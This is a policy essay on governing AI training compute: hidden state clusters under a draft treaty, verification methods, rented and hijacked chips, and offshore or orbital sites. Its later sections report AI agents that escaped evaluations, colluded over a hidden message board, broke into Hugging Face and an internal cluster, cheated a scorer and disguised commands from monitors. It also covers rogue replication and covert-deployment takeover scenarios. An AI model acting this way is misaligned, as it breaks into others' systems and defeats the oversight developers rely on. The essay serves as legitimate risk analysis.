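A host that could buy enough chips from China would have less to fear from an American cutoff, but for now the supply is small. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. According to a press report that September, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of an H100's theoretical speed, so the planned output would equal about 480,000 H100s, or 3% of the stock of AI chips that manufacturers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. Actual production may have differed from the plan.

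If Huawei exported a tenth of that output to a single host, the 48,000 H100-equivalents could pass the EU's threshold in six days and match the largest published run in about ten months, at the same 40% utilisation. China has little reason to export chips while its own companies are so short of them that they rent computing capacity abroad. That would change if Huawei's production caught up with domestic demand.

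The United States has tried to close this route. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, even outside the United States. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for a state to design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan. Chip factories now need a licence to deliver advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Companies based in Saudi Arabia cannot get "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight. The UAE qualifies because of its promotion in July.

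A Gulf state that turned to Huawei would therefore give up a large supply of better chips for a small supply of worse ones. This makes a switch unlikely, but the possibility still weakens American threats. Transformer reported in 2024 on the worry that blocking exports would push Arab countries towards China, and a host can exploit that worry without buying any Chinese chips.

Chinese supply would make more difference to states that can't get American chips, such as those under American arms embargoes. Washington has no shipments to withhold from them. If they built large clusters with Huawei's chips, China would be the government best placed to demand a say in what they trained.

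## States that hide clusters from an agreement

The Gulf states build their clusters in the open because no agreement limits what anyone trains there. If a treaty did limit training, a state that signed it but wanted to keep training anyway would have to hide its chips. Unlike a company, it would control the customs service and the officials who are supposed to look for the chips.

The most detailed draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of an agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to adopt it is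 missing. But its limits and deadlines are specific enough to work out what a cheating state could achieve.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and 1/500 of the largest run with a public estimate. Developers could train existing models further with up to 10^23 FLOP. For a new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's inspectorate and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The inspectorate could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

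Some existing models would exceed this limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They set the cap low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

The rules on chips are stricter still. Any set of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, gather them in such sites and submit a register, which it would update every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could keep using their chips remotely. Nobody could move chips without 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

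At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume each chip does useful computation about 2.5 times as fast, which shortens these times to one week and two years. On either assumption, a cluster just small enough to stay off the register would take years to break the cap.

### Three tasks for inspectors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) divides the enforcement of such a treaty into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. It compares eight sets of proposals and finds that they focus mostly on preventing misuse.

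Inspectors could prevent misuse with fairly crude methods. They could work at the site permanently, as American nuclear inspectors do at every commercial power plant. They could also install cameras, measure power use and switch off any chips whose work they cannot verify. Limiting the data links between chips would also help, because training requires far more traffic than answering queries. Low-communication training is narrowing that gap, however. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower cap does not in itself weaken this kind of control, since inspectors monitor every chip individually.

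That seems too optimistic for at least one important method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", in which a site keeps a log of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the log, for example by running some of the work again, and the site has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

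10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 690,000 chip-hours

A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. The forbidden run would need only 0.3% of them, so the log would have to be accurate to within 0.3%. If the cap were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a run at the cap would take more chip-hours than the site has in 90 days, so a much less accurate log would be enough. Inspectors who distrusted the log could still shut the site down, but that would also stop the owner's permitted work.

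The draft also lets states give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities. Governments would probably insist on this, but a state that wanted to cheat at a declared site would probably choose a sensitive one.

Tracking new chips depends on how few companies make the chips and their memory. The draft would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, because a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible. But a known factory could still under-report its output, and 2% of Huawei's planned production for 2026 would be nearly enough for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, so foreign inspectors would have to count the chips themselves.

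If they did this reliably, only chips made before the treaty could be missing. Finding hidden chips would then be mostly a one-time job, and the hidden stock would shrink as hardware failed. But manufacturers have already delivered millions of chips.

### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment looks too large for the building. A site a tenth as large has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel.

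They also estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 MW, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. A search for clusters of 100 chips would have to consider all of these and the many ordinary businesses that use as much electricity.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a single open study, which tested whether a computer program could recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller sites. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, more effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding them than outside researchers.

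The limit also depends on nobody trying to hide clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to conceal. Both they and Scher and colleagues want governments to adopt a treaty like this one, so their doubts about enforcing it deserve some weight.

Smaller clusters will also matter over time. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. After two years at that rate, 1,100 H100s could train a model that takes 10,000 today. Chips are becoming more efficient as well. Epoch AI's growth rates for the leading sites imply about 40% more computing per megawatt every year, so a 10 MW site will contain a larger cluster.

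The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. If the restrictions worked, they would slow this decline, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are even harder to find than a data center.

### What a hidden cluster could train

For each cluster size, the table shows how soon Scher and colleagues expect clusters above that size to be on the register, and what a cluster of that size could train at 40% utilisation.

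| H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 7 hours | 3 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | Day 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 400 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |

A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, could exceed the draft's cap in three days and the EU's threshold in a month. It would need four years to match the largest published run, or about 19 months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, the cluster would cost around $380 million, which most governments could afford.

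Such a cluster would defeat a treaty meant to hold everyone below 10^24 FLOP, but it would be much less of a threat to one meant only to prevent runs larger than today's. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s eight years to reach. That cap would be easier to enforce because it forbids much less, and it would permit a run twice the size of the largest one whose compute has been publicly estimated.

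The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to the appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take two years. A cluster of slightly under 1,000 chips might stay off the register until Day 100, by which time it could have finished three runs at the cap. Scher and colleagues want governments to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect. Even so, the treaty would be weakest in its first months, when the countries involved would probably trust each other least.

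### What public counts say about secrecy

Epoch AI's public map of large data centers gives some idea of how much outsiders can find. It covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025 and 44% in September 2026. Most of the remaining 56% is probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has documented, rather than in secret ones, because Epoch looks mainly for very large sites. The increase shows what a small research group can achieve with satellite images and permits. It is weak evidence that the group could find a site a government was hiding, since such a site would be among the last to appear on the map.

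More is known about who owns the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributed only to China as a whole, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

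This bound is very loose. A million chips as fast as H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, and a site of that size would be hard to hide. If a state had hidden that many chips, most would have to be in storage or spread across many sites.

Knowing who owns chips also doesn't reveal where they are. An American investigator may know that a Chinese company bought 50,000 chips but have to rely on the company to say where they are. If the company answers to the government under suspicion, its statement is weak evidence. A secret cluster can therefore contain chips with a known owner, and chips whose owner Epoch could not identify may not be hidden from inspectors at all, since they could simply be at a university.

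Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. It could therefore submit an incomplete register in good faith, and the United States would have trouble telling this from a lie.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

No single method reliably finds a hidden cluster, so inspectors would have to combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of evidence.

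| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; governments may have to replace older chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
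| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Anything spies or intercepted messages reveal | Other countries can hardly check it |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer could be enough to verify compliance if governments developed it fully, and that using several together would protect against the failure of any one. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. The hardware layers are not ready, and a determined state could probably get around them until research has advanced much further. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with much less preparation.

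Monitoring devices are also little help in finding chips that disappeared before anyone could install the devices, so the search for old chips would depend mainly on people and paperwork.

The most useful paperwork is probably the sales records of chip and server makers. Scher and colleagues propose collecting these for the previous few years and comparing them with each country's register. They expect that even a secret government programme bought its chips through traceable channels. If a country had received 500,000 chips according to the sales records but listed only 490,000 in its register, the inspectorate would want to see the missing 10,000 or proof of their destruction.

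Records can show that chips are missing but not where they are. An informant might supply the address for an inspector to visit. Scher and colleagues rate both sales records and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for finding clusters of any size down to 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about finding small sites, because these employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Their argument is convincing for informants but applies less to sales records, since a seller may have an invoice for 100 chips as well as for 10,000.

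The value of combining methods depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose that sales records have a 50% chance of exposing a certain cluster, informants 40% and satellites 30%. These numbers are only an illustration. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss the cluster is

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21

Three mediocre methods would then find a hidden cluster about four times out of five. But a state with a feared security service can silence informants, coach the staff whom inspectors interview and order a company to falsify its accounts, all at once, so the real chance of escape would be higher than 21%. Records held abroad, by an American chip designer or a Taiwanese factory, are valuable because the suspected state cannot alter them as easily.

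### Training spread over small sites

All of this becomes harder if a state splits one training run across many sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates that many small sites could in principle pass existing compute thresholds, though with steep losses near the frontier.

To prevent this, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are. It also restricts research on distributed training. These provisions settle whether such a run is legal, but an inspector who found one site below the registration limit would still have to prove that it was part of a larger cluster, because the site could look lawful by itself.

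Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. A run divided among small sites still needs the same total number of chips. Tracking works best for chips that inspectors have followed since they were made. For older chips it depends on the same incomplete sales records, so dividing a run this way is most dangerous in the early years of a treaty.

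### From suspicion to inspection

A state that had good reason to suspect a secret cluster could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to an undeclared site. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to send them, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

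Sending inspectors requires consensus in the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model for this part of the draft, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. The United States and China might refuse to sign a treaty without a veto, but the veto would make challenge inspections least reliable in the two countries best able to build a large secret cluster.

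A veto would at least be informative, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. But confirming a suspicion does not stop a programme. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, based partly on intelligence from its member states. North Korea refused, announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

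If inspectors confirmed a violation, the council could demand that the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits other members to carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the site. This threat is credible against a small country but much less so against a nuclear power.

Other members would also have little time to stop any but the largest runs. A state has five days to answer a formal inquiry under the draft, according to MIRI, but 10,000 H100s can complete a run at the cap in three. The model would then already exist, and confiscating the chips would not remove every copy. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s lasts 145 days. If a whistleblower reported it halfway through, the other members would have ten weeks to agree on an inspection and get the site switched off.

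## AI systems that acquire compute on their own

In this scenario, an AI system gets control of AI chips without its developer's permission and uses them to train a successor, which could be a new model or an improved version of itself. The system might need no human accomplices, whereas a state that hides a cluster has to trust the engineers who run it, any of whom could become an informant.

An AI system would need far less compute to run copies of itself than to train a new model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so it would fit in the combined 1.28 terabytes of memory of 16 H100s. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, those chips would cost $40 an hour to rent. MIRI's draft treaty would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go unregistered. To repeat the largest published training run in 100 days, the system would need about 9,000 times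 that many chips.

Further training of an existing model falls in between. Using 10^23 FLOP for this, the limit for such training in MIRI's draft, would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost the system roughly $175,000.

A system could seek more compute without an unusual goal, because more compute helps with almost any hard problem. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training, in which developers reward models for solving a problem, or appearing to solve it, by whatever means the models find. A system's reason to train a successor is less obvious, since the new model might not share its goals. The system might do better to run more copies of itself.

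### Where the chips could come from

An AI system could earn money, honestly or by fraud, and rent chips like any other customer. It could also persuade or pay people to rent chips for it, or work through a company. Using people or a company would avoid some of the difficulties of having no legal identity, but it would give a government someone to question and arrest.

Taking over other people's computers costs nothing, but most computers on the internet have no AI chips. Owners of machines with AI chips would probably notice if the chips stopped doing their paid work. Training on thousands of hijacked machines would also face all the problems of training on scattered hardware.

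An AI system could get by far the most compute from its developer's own cluster. AI developers use agents to write code and run experiments on company machines, so some agents already have legitimate access to chips. A 1 GW site, such as Anthropic's in Indiana, could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. An agent that misused such a site would not have to move anything. The chips would remain under the same laws, and the developer would keep paying for the electricity.

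### The price of a rented run

At 40% utilisation, one H100 does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The cost of renting enough chips for a run is therefore

cost = total FLOP ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) × price per chip-hour

By October 2026, $2.50 was a little too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at specialist cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. One of these companies, Nebius, raised its price for H100s without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

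| Price per H100-hour | $10 million buys | 10^25 FLOP costs | 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (illustration) | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $17 million | $870 million |
| $2.74 (transactions) | 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $19 million | $950 million |
| $3.53 (advertised median) | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $25 million | $1.2 billion |
| $4.50 (Nebius, on demand) | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $31 million | $1.6 billion |

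Using newer chips wouldn't change the cost much. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, which counts as 2.3 H100s under American export rules, so the largest run would cost about $1.3 billion on B200s. Prices also change quickly. On the trading platform Ornn, the H100 rate rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour on 7 September, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. These cost estimates cover only the final run. Developers normally use a lot of compute on experiments first, and a system training its first model would probably need to do the same.

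Many people would notice an order for the largest run. At $950 million, it would exceed Nebius's entire revenue for the second quarter of 2026 ($582 million). A single provider's quote for 128 servers, or about 1,000 H100s, was newsworthy enough to appear in Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The largest run needs over 140 times as many for 100 days. That many might not be available at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that on-demand capacity for every type of chip was sold out early in the year and that customers who had capacity would not give it up. A buyer without a long contract would have to negotiate with several providers, all of which would want to know who was paying.

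Smaller runs would attract much less attention. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft, costs about $1.9 million at the October transaction price and needs 290 H100s for 100 days. Many start-ups place orders of that size. At the EU's threshold, the order grows to 2,900 chips and $19 million. A provider would look at that order more closely but could still take it for a well-funded company's. Rented compute could therefore be enough to exceed a strict cap on training, even if it were far too little to train a frontier model.

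### From copying to training

Most research on this danger has focused on AI systems copying themselves. In November 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents spread without human control and pay for their own computing. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents capturing 5% of the revenue from one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

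At the October 2026 transaction price, $300 million would buy 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of the compute used in the largest published training run. The $300 million estimate shows how much money is available, but it assumes that agents could win that share of a criminal market from people who already work in it. In the scenario analysed, agents would also mainly run copies of themselves, which they could do on chips spread over many small sites.

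The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured some of the necessary skills. Its tests cover four stages: getting a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it, and keeping access. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

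Models did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at copying themselves and keeping access. AISI considered success in the real world unlikely, because the tasks are simplified and a real system would have to complete many of them in a row without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, for example, its chance of passing all four would be

0.6^4 ≈ 0.13

A system that fails can try again, and ten independent attempts at those odds would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, however, because a provider that caught one would look for others like it, and a weakness that stopped one copy would probably stop the rest.

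The scores are also more than a year old, and none of the four stages includes training a model. A system that could buy compute and keep running on it would still have to gather data, design a training run and keep that run going through hardware failures. Meta's experience with Llama 3 shows that software can do much of the work of keeping a run going.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence from outside a controlled test is an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate, got access to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased OpenAI research model drove most of this activity.

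OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work so that they could cheat it. They weren't trying to escape from OpenAI or obtain more chips.

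OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that acquired computing power by pooling it, along with their work, across separate evaluations. OpenAI had assigned each agent compute for its own task, and hundreds of them diverted it to a shared project. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others.

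The agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. Between 13 and 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the cluster supports virtual machines, the simulated computers on which agents carry out their tasks, but does not say that it trains models.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents paid for compute or tried to train a successor. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, which would have brought a person into the scheme, but another objected. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can take over machines, but only weak evidence about what it takes to assemble a training cluster. Much of the agents' effort was disorganised, and some agents blocked each other's work.

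The investigation also had limits. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read without relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they believed the report disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. Their investigation covered events only through 13 July, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what happened in its research cluster, the part most relevant here.

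### Diverting a developer's cluster

Before the incident, METR had studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For the study, conducted in February and March 2026, the companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to unpublished information about how they monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it robust against a company's efforts to find and remove it. METR expected this to change considerably within months, and tentatively planned another round of the study for late 2026.

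The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without explanation, so METR had reason to stay on good terms with them. METR's conclusion is also about running agents, which can do a lot with a few hundred chips. A frontier training run would occupy most of a large site for weeks, and engineers waiting for those chips would soon ask why they were unavailable.

Diverting a small part of a site would be less conspicuous. One per cent of a 1 GW site is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the six days from 13 to 19 July, they could have done about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap in MIRI's draft. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, 68 days before the alert that led OpenAI to uncover their activity. In 68 days, the same chips could have done more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. The 68-day period is only an illustration, because messages are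 much easier to overlook than missing chips. But Meta lost up to 10% of its cluster's time to interruptions while training Llama 3, so a developer that looked only at total lost time might not notice another 1%.

Tracking each job's purpose would be a better safeguard. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse compute. A frontier developer can do this more easily than an outside regulator because the developer owns the chips and knows which experiments it has approved. So a regulator that relies on the developer's reports can learn of a diverted run only after the developer does. At OpenAI, one team saw some of the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand what the messages meant.

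Agents might not need a separate training run. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes an alternative in a 2026 essay of her personal views, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Agents could set up a lasting covert deployment inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and then influence the new models the company trains. The company itself would pay for the training and supply the chips. Officials could know the run's size and location and have full power to halt it, yet see no reason to do so.

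Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months of her essay, or by about the end of February 2027. She considers it plausible that control over future models would follow. The July agents did not try very hard to stay hidden from people, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden. There is no comparable evidence for several further steps in her argument, such as keeping each new model loyal to the group.

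### Payment, detection and shutdown

For now, an AI system's ability to pay limits how much compute it could rent. It also has no legal identity, and a provider that leases 145,000 chips will want a contract with someone it can sue. Getting better at earning money would not remove this second obstacle, though a human partner or an existing company might. In AISI's simplified tests, obtaining money and compute were already among the models' strongest skills, so identity checks offer less protection when an order is for only a few hundred chips.

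Detection can be very fast when a developer monitors its models. Judging its own monitors in hindsight, OpenAI says the ones it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if those monitors had been running on these evaluations. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A 1 GW site can do only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so a developer that followed this rule, and whose monitors worked, could stop any large run long before it finished.

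The agents' behaviour in July gives some reason to doubt the monitors. METR found that agents had successfully disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These cases were small, and the disguises were directed at the scorer, but staff who investigate an incident rely on the same kind of record. If agents got better at falsifying it, a developer would need evidence the agents could not alter, such as power readings or a separate log of which chips were busy.

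Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the evaluations and quarantined the research model's weights. Nobody can quarantine weights that are already public, and a system built on an open model would not have to steal its own weights. AISI estimated in 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

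Governments could still try to stop these runs by ordering the owners of the chips to end them. They could not put pressure on the AI system itself, because it has no citizenship, assets or family. A cloud company could end a rented run within minutes of receiving an order. If the run used hijacked machines, officials would have to reach many owners in several countries, some of whom might not know that their machines were involved. By 2030, AI systems acting alone could plausibly rent or seize enough compute for runs of 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps 10^25. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP outside a developer's own clusters remains unlikely, because the system would have to hide its use of hundreds of millions of chip-hours from the people who sell them.

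## Permissive states compared with stateless places

An AI system that rents or hijacks chips uses them wherever somebody has already installed them, and today that is nearly always on some state's land. But no government owns the high seas or outer space, and capacity there may grow quickly. Which of the two leaves the larger gap in regulation depends on how much compute an operator could reach in each place, how likely someone is to use it for a run that other governments want to stop, and how hard it would be to stop the run. As a rough formula:

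gap = compute within reach × chance that someone uses it this way × chance that nobody stops the run in time

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that somebody would use a site for a forbidden run or the chance that they would get away with it, but the amount of compute at each site narrows the answer. Stargate UAE will have 1 GW if G42 completes it by 2030. A 100 MW barge on the high seas by then is possible but unlikely, and the few dozen satellites that SpaceX might have in orbit would carry about 4 MW of computing equipment. Even if somebody were certain to use the barge for a forbidden run and get away with it, the regulatory gap in the Gulf would still be larger if the two chances there multiplied to more than 10%, as 40% and 30% do. With the same certainty assumed for the satellites, the threshold would be 0.4%.

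The amount of compute matters less if governments also fear small runs. A 100-day run at the EU's threshold needs about 3 MW, which a ship, a single rocket's load of satellites or an ordinary commercial building could supply. For a run of that size, the comparison between permissive states and stateless places depends almost entirely on the two chances.

### The argument for permissive states

The argument that permissive states are a larger regulatory gap than stateless places has four premises. The first is that a frontier cluster needs power, land and staff in one place, and states with working infrastructure can provide more of all three than any ship can.

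The second premise is that lenders need enforceable legal title. Someone who lends billions of dollars against a cluster wants to be able to seize the chips if the borrower defaults, which requires courts that recognise the claim. Alibaba's company Apex could take Speedmatrix's equipment as collateral because both firms operated in countries with such courts. This is a reason not to put a cluster on a barge that belongs to no state, but it doesn't apply to registered ships, which owners routinely mortgage.

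The third premise is sovereignty. International law forbids one state's officials to search or arrest people on another state's territory without that state's consent, and a treaty cannot require a state that never signed it to let inspectors in. The last premise is that a host has reasons not to look too closely at tenants who bring it money and influence.

The best counterargument is that sovereignty also gives outsiders a government to bargain with. A host government's foreign bank accounts and need for more chips give outsiders leverage, and the government can cut a cluster's power the same day it agrees to act. Within weeks of the United States publishing its rule on rented chips, Malaysia promised to comply.

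This reply works well where the host depends on American chips and the US government wants the run stopped, but less well for other governments. Bargaining also takes time, and a 1 GW site can repeat the largest published run in two weeks, so a host could protect its tenant by drawing out the negotiations until the run was finished.

### The argument for the sea and orbit

The argument for stateless places starts from the same point about bargaining, since a cluster on the high seas or in orbit has no host government that could switch it off. The rules are also unsettled. Lawyers disagree about when a floating data center is a ship, and no convention mentions AI training at sea or in orbit. Capacity in orbit could grow quickly after 2030 if Starship works. Starmind would have about 1.3 GW by 2035 if it had as many satellites by then as Starlink has now.

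Even with that growth, orbital capacity would be less than an eighth of the roughly 11 GW that the UAE and Saudi Arabia together plan, although much of that 11 GW exists only on paper. Starmind would also remain under American jurisdiction.

Ships and satellites are normally governed by the law of the state that registers them, and an operator with no state at all would be worse off. An operator at sea can therefore choose among states, and a venture there may amount to picking a lenient one.

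Operating at sea or in orbit gives an operator more permissive states to choose from. On land, an operator needs a lenient state that can also supply a gigawatt of power, whereas the state that registers a ship or spacecraft only has to be lenient. The Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, could never power a large cluster but could register a ship that carries one.

### Flags of convenience

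Shipowners often choose their regulator by registering their ships in another country. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, reports that at the start of 2026 owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers. These three are open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions on nationality.

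| Register | Share of world shipping capacity |
|---|---|
| Liberia | 17.4% |
| Panama | 15.2% |
| Marshall Islands | 12.5% |
| Together | 45.1% |

The shares come from The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) and measure deadweight tonnage, the weight ships can carry. World Ports' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, which uses UNCTAD data for 1 January 2025, has the same figures for Liberia and Panama, but its total of 46.5% does not match the sum of the three shares. It also reports that the three registers have only 16.2% of the world's vessels, so their ships are much larger than average.

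The five largest open registers seem to attract shipowners without becoming a refuge for unsafe ships. The International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including their record in port inspections and the conventions they have ratified. According to Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table*, each of the five had at most one negative mark.

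This suggests that a flag of convenience does not free a ship from all rules, but it is weak evidence about AI because the ratings measure compliance with existing conventions, and none covers training. Registers also have a reason to keep standards up because port inspectors detain badly run ships. Liberia might well enforce an AI convention if it joined one, but a data center ship could stay away from port for months, leaving inspectors few opportunities to check it.

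Registers also respond to pressure. Panama removed tankers in the Iranian "shadow fleet", which helps Iran evade sanctions. Lloyd's List reports that a former chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission praised the removals, and that Panama's fleet shrank by only 1.9%. The US government has even more direct leverage over the other two large registers, because private companies based in Virginia run them.

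A ship dropped by one register can, however, try another. World Ports notes that flag-hopping surged as sanctions and regulations tightened. Some owners invent a registration, and UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) mentions work on international guidelines partly meant to address this fraud. Unlike a data center in Abu Dhabi, a data center ship could change its host by filing papers, at least until no register would accept it.

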